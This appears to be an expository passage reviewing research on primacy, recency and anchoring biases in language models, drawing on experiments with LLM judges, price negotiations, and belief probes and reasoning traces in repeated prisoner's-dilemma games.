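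Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, repeated Asch's experiment with three chat models that are now well behind the current ones. He generated 200 sets of three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, and used each set to describe two job candidates, one with the favourable adjectives first and the other with them last. When GPT-4o saw both candidates together, it chose the one with the favourable adjectives first 65.5% of the time and the other 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose each equally often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose.

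He then had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5, which is closer to what Asch did:

| Model | Higher rating with favourable adjectives first | Same rating | Higher rating with unfavourable adjectives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 67.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 39.5% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 77.5% | 17.5% |

All three models gave more weight to the adjectives that came last, the opposite of Asch's subjects. The differences are too lopsided to be chance, even for Claude, whose pairs split 35 to 10. GPT-4o showed primacy when it compared two people and recency when it judged one, with the same adjectives on the same day. An agent in a repeated game has a single partner to judge, so its situation is closer to the separate ratings than to the comparisons.

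### From shuffled examples to numbered rounds

The recency effect that Zhao and colleagues found was a tendency to repeat the latest answer. In a game, the model's earlier answers are its own moves, and its partner's moves are closer to part of the question. The same tendency might therefore make an agent repeat its own last move, as the agents in Han and colleagues' experiment seemed to do, instead of overreacting to its partner's.

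The examples in a labelling prompt are also separate cases that follow one rule, so moving one doesn't change what the others mean, but a partner's defection can mean something different in another round. If a model uses something like Gao and Gao's circuit in games, it may match the current round to similar earlier ones. Round 1 would then be a poor match for round 20, because it is the only round with no moves before it.

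Numbered rounds let an experimenter separate a bias towards part of the prompt from a bias towards the first encounter. Shuffled examples have no order except their position in the text, but a record can list round 1 at the bottom and still label it round 1. The experimenter would take the written records proposed earlier, with two defections at the start or in the middle, and list each one both from oldest to newest and from newest to oldest. Reversing the list moves the early defections to the end of the text but leaves the middle ones in the middle.

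| What the agent overweights | Oldest round listed first | Newest round listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | Defects more after early defections | Does not defect more after early defections |
| End of the text | Does not defect more after early defections | Defects more after early defections |
| First encounter | Defects more after early defections | Defects more after early defections |

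One pair of records wouldn't be enough, because half of Gao and Gao's prompts moved by more than a nat for reasons specific to the prompt. A single record with an early defection could therefore easily suggest primacy or recency where neither exists. The experimenter should vary the move labels, payoffs and wording, as Fitch varied the documents, and average over the versions.

In a live game, unlike in a finished record, the opening defection is both the earliest and the latest evidence an agent has when it chooses its move in round 2. Under the discounted rule described earlier, an agent with a γ of 0.9 would then put the chance that its partner cooperates next at 0.32. With a γ of 0.31, the fastest forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips, the estimate would be only 0.19, because the agent has also discounted its neutral prior. One cooperative move would raise the estimate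 to 0.73 with a γ of 0.31, but to only 0.51 with a γ of 0.9. An agent that forgets quickly would therefore soon expect cooperation again if its partner kept cooperating, but a partner that retaliates would keep giving it new defections, which count most in its estimate.

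## Anchoring: when a first number pulls later judgments

Researchers study anchoring by showing people an uninformative number and testing whether it pulls their later estimates towards it. In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

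The anchoring index measures the strength of this pull:

(estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If anchors of 20 and 80 lead to estimates of 40 and 58, the index is (58 − 40)/(80 − 20), or 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that people usually score around 0.4 to 0.6.

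### Suggested numbers and random numbers

Huang and colleagues asked 11 language models 100 questions. In 60 of them, the prompt suggested a number, for instance by asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before asking how many it has. In the other 40, the prompt only mentioned a number, for instance by saying that a slot machine stopped on 114 before asking how much a pelican weighs.

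The average index with suggested numbers ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B. These averages are somewhat too high because Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of each question's index, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor also counted as anchoring. The slot machine clearly affected GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on only 5 to 15% of questions, compared with about a third for suggested numbers. The two tests used different measures, but we would expect a gap if models treat a suggested number as a hint, since someone who asks about 2,500 fjords may have a reason for choosing that figure.

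An anchor can also change the probabilities behind an answer without changing the answer. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo measured the probability that six small, older open models assigned to each answer from 0% to 100%. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 raised the median model's expected answer by 7.17 points, or 13% of the gap between the anchors (an index of 0.13). However, a model that repeated the anchor 13% of the time and otherwise ignored it would show the same shift. In a game, an agent that repeated what it saw in this way would copy its partner's defection, which would look like ordinary retaliation.

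Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the connections inside a model that carry the anchor. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions and began each with a sentence about a slot machine, which showed either a number or a row of Xs. All four models' answers shifted towards the number. Adding the shifts from low and high anchors gives an index of roughly 0.34 for the Qwen model tuned to follow instructions, but only 0.09 for the corresponding Llama model.

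To find the connections responsible, they ran the prompt with the Xs but replaced the activity outside a chosen set of connections with activity from the prompt with the number. The best sets preserved most of the difference between the two prompts. Within each model, low and high anchors worked through closely related connections. These were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama. Huang and colleagues had concluded that anchoring happens in early layers after tracing it only in a Llama model, on ten questions.

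Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when their confidence was high and shifted toward them when it was low, regardless of the models' accuracy. An agent in a repeated game has the least information about its partner at the start, so an anchor should have the most influence then and lose some of it as evidence accumulates.

This also makes the results for current models harder to interpret. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang told models that the same numbers came either from an unrelated random-number generator or from a reliable source. Each number was the true answer multiplied or divided by 1.5. When the number was labeled random, Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95 (on a logarithmic scale), so its estimates followed the number almost completely. The index was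 only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, and it was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

But GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary test that Jhang dropped it from the formal anchoring tests. A model that can already answer a question doesn't need a hint, but no agent can know in advance whether a new partner will cooperate. Small anchoring effects on factual questions are therefore weak evidence that the same models would resist an anchor in a game.

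### When a model sees an earlier score

Language models often grade texts over several rounds of revision, with earlier scores still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had this score drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4 and didn't tell the models.

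The note lowered the average scores of seven of the eight models by more than chance would explain. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, and the share of texts Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points. Labels had a similar effect to numbers. In a classification task from industry, a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of correct judgments to that label.

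Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, but most of the change in the probabilities came from the presence of a failing score, and much less from how low it was. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. The anchoring index compares a high anchor with a low one, so it would be close to zero within the range of failing scores. The models may instead have treated the note as information that an earlier judge had rejected the text, which would be worth considering if it were true. A partner's first defection is also relevant information, so it resembles the failing score more than the number from the wheel of fortune.

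### Opening offers in negotiation

An opening offer is more informative than a random number but less reliable than plain evidence. A high asking price may mean that the seller won't accept much less, but sellers also open high as a tactic.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of language models negotiate the price of 161 items, twice each. In one condition, the prompt told the seller to use the anchoring effect by opening above its target price. In another, it also told the buyer about the tactic. A buyer scored 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price the researchers considered acceptable. A drop of 0.4 in this score means the buyer paid more by 28% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices.

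| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's loss from the tactic, not told about it | Buyer's loss from the tactic, told about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Without the anchoring tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled on $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled on $2,450. The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300, an index of 1.5, which is hard to attribute to the opening number alone. The seller also came down by only $300 instead of $400. The instruction to use the tactic may have made the seller a tougher bargainer throughout, and the experiment didn't hold its later offers fixed.

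Telling the buyer about the tactic makes the opening offer less informative about what the seller will accept. The remaining loss should therefore be closer to the effect of anchoring alone, although it still includes the effect of any extra toughness by the seller. A warned buyer may also bargain harder. GPT-4o still lost almost as much as it did without the warning, while QwQ lost nothing on average.

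In 32 of 50 negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined, GPT-4o was more satisfied as a buyer when the seller had opened with a high price, even though the agreed price was higher. They suggest that the buyer saw the seller's concession as a success. Contrast theories predicted a similar reaction to early defections in Lount and colleagues' experiments. An opening move can therefore leave the other side worse off and still make later behaviour look generous.

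### Does reasoning reduce anchoring?

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but their results differ between the two reasoning models they tested. OpenAI's o1 got better prices than GPT-4o in every condition, but a high opening offer worsened its price as much as GPT-4o's unless the prompt revealed the tactic. The high offer worsened QwQ's price less than Qwen2.5's, whether or not the prompt revealed the tactic. The Qwen comparison is the better one because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5.

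Huang and colleagues also found the least anchoring overall in two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o showed only slightly more. Suggested numbers clearly affected DeepSeek-R1 on 19 of 60 questions, Qwen3 on 20 and GPT-4o on 22. A prompt that made ordinary models reason in two stages reduced the share of affected questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B.

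In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), however, Lou and Sun found that GPT models still showed anchoring when prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the hint. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two similar remedies on one model and one task, and neither reduced the note's overall effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from using "reasoning" to mean two different things. Most of the favourable results come from models that developers trained to reason at length, and most of the unfavourable ones from ordinary models with an added instruction. Such training doesn't always prevent anchoring, though, since DeepSeek-R1 still lowered its scores after seeing an earlier score.

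The type of anchor probably matters too. Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions, and a model that reasons carefully about an expert's opinion may end up using it. DeepSeek-R1 also had no reason to doubt the earlier score, but o1 resisted the high opening better once the prompt warned that the seller was using a tactic. Reasoning may therefore help mainly when the prompt gives the model a reason to dismiss the number, although QwQ did better than Qwen2.5 even without a warning.

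### Is a first defection an anchor?

A partner's first move is evidence about the partner, so giving it weight is not in itself an error. This differs from the wheel of fortune experiment, where the number had nothing to do with the question and any influence it had on the answer was a mistake.

The anchoring index makes the difference clear. Suppose an agent estimates the chance that its partner will cooperate next, and we treat an opening cooperation as an anchor of 100% and an opening defection as an anchor of 0%. With the uniform prior used earlier, the correct estimates after one round are 2/3 and 1/3. The index is therefore 0.33, nearly as high as for the wheel, without any bias at all. If the partner then makes the same *m* moves in both cases, the correct index falls to

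1/(*m* + 3),

which is 0.08 after nine more rounds and 0.03 after thirty. Only an index above this could indicate anchoring.

Even if people give a first encounter too much weight, this may not be anchoring. A common explanation of anchoring is that people start from the first value and then adjust too little. Shteingart and colleagues' rule for the button experiment has the same form, because it starts from the first payoff. But that payoff was evidence about the button, and the students gave it too much weight, which is primacy. An anchor affects judgments even when it deserves no weight.

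GPT-4's behaviour in Akata and colleagues' game also looks unlike anchoring. Much of an anchor's effect has often persisted despite warnings and instructions, but GPT-4 stopped retaliating once it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

To show anchoring in a game, an experimenter would need a first move that the agent knows is random. The prompt could announce that a coin flip decides the partner's move in round 1 and that the partner chooses for itself afterwards. The partner would defect against half of the agents in that round and cooperate with the rest, then follow the same script with everyone. The first round should not count towards the score, because an agent that lost points in it might defect to win them back. The first move would then carry no information, so it should make no difference to later cooperation.

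As in Jhang's experiment, other agents should see the same first moves labeled as the partner's choice. Suppose agents cooperate in 80% of later rounds after a random cooperation and 74% after a random defection, but in 85% and 45% when the partner chose the move. The partner's choice of opening then makes a difference of 40 points, and anchoring could account for about 6 of them. The experimenter should also ask the agents whether the first move was random or chosen by the partner, since a model like Qwen3-8B, which followed random numbers almost completely, might ignore the label.

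A closer copy of the wheel experiment would use a number instead of a move. Before round 1, the experimenter would tell the agent that a wheel had stopped at 10 or 65, and ask whether the chance that the partner cooperates is higher or lower than that percentage. If agents given 10 then cooperated less than agents given 65 against the same scripted partner, the partner's behaviour could not explain the difference.

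## What the opponent's first move leaves inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from agents' behavior, and the same move can have several causes. An agent that defects in round 15 may be giving too much weight to round 1, or it may be reacting to round 14. With open models, researchers can also look for traces of the opponent's first move in the numbers a model computes before it chooses.

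Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In each round, both players chose A or B. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so neither letter stood for cooperation. The opponent drew each move independently with fixed probabilities, so it never reacted to the model and the order of its moves carried no information. The prompt listed every past round.

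### Reading a move off the hidden state

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact off this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the hidden state, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from examples. To read the opponent's first move, a researcher trains the probe on hidden states from many games along with the correct answers, then tests it on new games. The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe does no better than guessing, either the hidden state doesn't contain the fact or a weighted sum can't extract it.

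Sobotka and colleagues trained probes to read the opponent's earlier moves from the model's hidden state in round 15, taken at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs its move. They counted how many passes through the training data each probe needed to reach 80% accuracy. In Llama 3.1 70B, the only model for which they report this, the first and latest moves were the easiest to read, and about 20 passes were enough for nearly perfect readings of both. Moves from the middle rounds took the most training.

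They also compared hidden states across games and found larger differences associated with the opponent's first move than with its type, even though the type determined how the opponent would play. This may be the same finding in another form, because a probe that learns in small steps tends to pick up large differences first. The probe's slow training on the middle moves means only that they are harder to extract, not that the model has lost them.

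The opponent's first move also comes first in the record, and models often treat the beginning and end of a text differently from its middle. Sobotka and colleagues tried other letters for the moves and rearranged other parts of the prompt, but kept the rounds in order. Their result therefore can't distinguish a lasting effect of the first encounter from an effect of its position at the top of the record. It also doesn't show how an opening defection would compare with an opening A.

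### Belief updates that shrink

In another test, the prompt described two types of opponent. In one example, type 1 played A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. After every round, a probe read off the probabilities b₁ and b₂ that the model was facing each type. If the opponent plays a, Bayes' rule requires that

log(b₂/b₁) after the move − log(b₂/b₁) before the move = log(π₂(a)/π₁(a)),

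where π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that the two types play a.

Suppose both types seem equally likely and the opponent plays A. The right-hand side is log(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, so the odds of type 2 should rise from 1 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. An update of half the correct size would raise the odds only to 1.5, a probability of 0.60.

Across 800 games, the updates in Llama 3.1 70B were about the right size in early rounds and too small in later ones. The correlation between the actual and correct updates also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Random errors in the probe's readings could lower the correlation, but they wouldn't by themselves make the average update smaller. Sobotka and colleagues found similar declines in the other two open models. They also asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their beliefs, since their hidden states aren't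 public. The stated beliefs showed the same pattern, though the decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned in writing first.

A first impression could persist because the agent updates too little on later moves. Suppose a friendly partner cooperates 80% of the time and a hostile one 20%, and the agent starts with even odds. Each move should change the odds by a factor of 4. The agent updates correctly in the first two rounds, but after that it makes only a quarter of the correct update in log-odds, so each later move changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. If the partner defects twice and then cooperates six times, the agent ends up with a 0.33 probability that the partner is friendly. If the two defections come at any point after round 2 instead, it ends up at 0.97. The correct probability is above 0.99 in both cases, so this agent has a true order effect.

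But updates can shrink even when early evidence counts no more than late evidence. Suppose the hidden state stores the share of cooperative moves so far, and the probe reads the belief from this share. The second move can change the share by up to a half, and the tenth by at most a tenth. The first move's influence shrinks too, so after ten rounds every move counts equally. To show primacy, Sobotka and colleagues would have had to reorder the same moves and find that the final belief changed.

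Other experiments also make it doubtful that late updates are too small in general. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that ten open models made updates only about 30 to 48% of the correct size after reading just one piece of evidence, so updates can be too small without a long record. In the coin-flip task in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters, often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

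In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose laboratory experiments in batches and found the opposite problem, with all five overreacting to new results. The models' beliefs changed most after the first batch, which mainly replaced what they had assumed before seeing any data. An agent that overreacted this way to a partner's latest moves would soon abandon a bad first impression.

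### Readable information may go unused

Even a clear trace of the first move may have no effect on what the model does next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

Sobotka and colleagues tried to change the model's belief about its opponent's strategy by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state. This pushed the decoded belief towards a different strategy. In the repeated games, it also brought the model's choices closer to those it made when the opponent really had that strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

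This weak effect could mean that the model makes little use of its belief, or that the probe's weights don't point to the part of the hidden state the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the second explanation plausible. In that experiment, the features that best matched a probe for true and false statements were often not the ones that affected the model's answers. Features chosen partly for their level of activity changed the answers nearly three times as often. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise recommends combining probes with steering, because a readable signal may be unconnected to the model's choices.

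The payoffs give evidence, independent of steering, that the models make poor use of what they have worked out. Llama's own play earned only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, while always choosing the best reply to the belief decoded from its hidden state would have earned more than 97%. Part of the gap came from a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. In a game where A means "cooperate", this preference alone could hide a trace of an early defection.

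None of these tests manipulated the model's internal trace of the first move. A direct test would be to train a probe on the opponent's move in round 1, use it to reverse that trace in round 15, and see whether the model's next move changes. Reversing the trace of a middle move in the same way would help show whether any effect is specific to the first move.

### Belief read sentence by sentence

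In their study of reasoning traces, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube looked at belief and action in a prisoner's dilemma. Their 14-billion-parameter model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the five kinds of opponent described earlier.

The researchers divided the model's written reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut off the rest and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five kinds of opponent the model was facing and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. The probabilities the model gave to the answer letters produced one curve for belief and another for action across each round's reasoning. Deleting individual sentences changed the model's predictions for some later ones, so at least part of the written reasoning influenced what followed.

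These readings are the model's answers to a question. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes of the hidden state were usually more accurate than such answers, so the curves may understate what the model had inferred.

The table compares the readings before the first sentence and after the last. It omits grim trigger because the best reply to it changes once the model has defected.

| Opponent | Right opponent named, before reasoning | Right opponent named, after reasoning | Probability of defecting, before reasoning | Probability of defecting, after reasoning |
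|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Reasoning made the model much more likely to defect against all four opponents. It should have cooperated with tit-for-tat, but defecting was the best choice against the other three. Against the random opponent, it usually chose well without knowing who it was playing.

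Misidentifying tit-for-tat explains only part of the mistake, because the model did not always cooperate even when it identified the strategy correctly. After reasoning, it named tit-for-tat correctly in 51% of rounds, but its average probability of cooperating across all rounds was only 0.35. Even if it never cooperated in the other rounds, its average in the correctly identified ones could have been at most 0.68.

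### How tit-for-tat comes to look like a constant defector

As mutual defections fill the visible record, the model increasingly mistakes tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. Some of this confusion is unavoidable, because after ten visible rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and the constant defector have identical records. A player who knew that the five kinds of opponent were equally common should give each of these three a probability of about one-third. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that giving the right answer a low probability isn't always a reasoning error.

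However, such a player should test the opponent before settling on constant defection. It could cooperate once, defect in the next round, and resume cooperating only if the opponent cooperated in that round. With a 70% chance of another round, the test loses 1 point compared with constant defection if the opponent never cooperates again, and gains about 3.6 points if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. The test is worthwhile whenever the opponent is more than 22% likely to be playing tit-for-tat.

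*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces reasoning in which an older Gemini model came close to this idea. After eight rounds of mutual defection, Gemini wrote that its opponent might have "become locked into mutual defection". But it compared only the next round's payoffs, which were 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting if the opponent defected again, and it defected.

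In the reasoning-trace study, of the tit-for-tat rounds in which the model settled on the wrong opponent, 94.6% had the right one earlier in the trace. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this as the model retracting a correct belief. But its answers could swing widely within a trace, and some traces had more than 70 sentences. Thirteen random guesses among five opponents would include the right one 94.5% of the time. The 94.6% figure would be more convincing alongside a count of how often the model also named and then dropped wrong answers, such as grim trigger.

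One trace from round 10 does look like a real retraction. From about sentence 50 to sentence 67, the model gave tit-for-tat a probability close to 1. It then returned to its own defection in round 3 and began to express doubt about its conclusion. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to zero and the probability of defecting was rising. Round 3 was still in the prompt, so an early move influenced the decision directly, but that move was the model's own rather than its opponent's.

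The model also became more confident as a game went on, whether it was right or wrong, and it expressed confusion less often in later rounds. A player who is certain that its opponent always defects has no reason to give up a point to test that belief.

### A stored trace or a belief that confirms itself

An early defection could therefore affect later play in two ways. The model could keep a strong trace of the first move and give it too much weight when choosing. Or the first move could trigger lock-in, and the resulting record could support a wrong belief long after that move no longer matters. If this state becomes stable, game theorists call it a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players correctly predict the moves they see but may be wrong about what would follow a move they never make. For example, a model that defects forever against tit-for-tat correctly predicts a defection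 every time, but may wrongly believe that tit-for-tat would still defect if the model cooperated.

Once the first round has left the prompt, only the second route can operate. In the reasoning-trace study, the prompt held the last ten rounds, so round 1 was gone by round 12. Yet the model's belief in tit-for-tat was lowest, and its probability of defecting highest, in rounds 21 to 30, when the prompt showed no moves from before round 11. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, round 1 was still in the prompt and the opponent never reacted, so the experiment concerns only the first route.

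The evidence for the second route is stronger because it includes a change in behaviour, but it comes from a single small model. The model, rather than a hostile opponent, must have started the sequence by defecting, because tit-for-tat always opens with cooperation and these opponents made no mistakes. If tit-for-tat defected by mistake in round 1, the model's retaliation could start the same sequence, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't test this.

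If a lack of evidence about the partner keeps mutual defection going, another source of evidence should help end it. In their study of communication, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the probability of neutral Gemma agents returning to cooperation after a mutual defection was 0.22 with messages and 0.09 without. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One sent a message saying it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both did in round 18. A message lets an agent show its intentions without first losing points by cooperating alone. Messages may also simply make agents more cooperative, so this result is consistent with the second route but doesn't prove it.

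A partner that cooperates whatever the model does can also correct a wrong belief. Against the opponent that always cooperated, the model's average probability for the right answer rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten. Its probability of defecting also rose, from 0.60 to 0.92, because it had learned that it could exploit this opponent safely. Its moves alone would look much like its lasting defection against tit-for-tat. With an open model, reading the belief behind each move could help researchers tell a grudge from exploitation. Akata and colleagues couldn't read GPT-4's beliefs this way.
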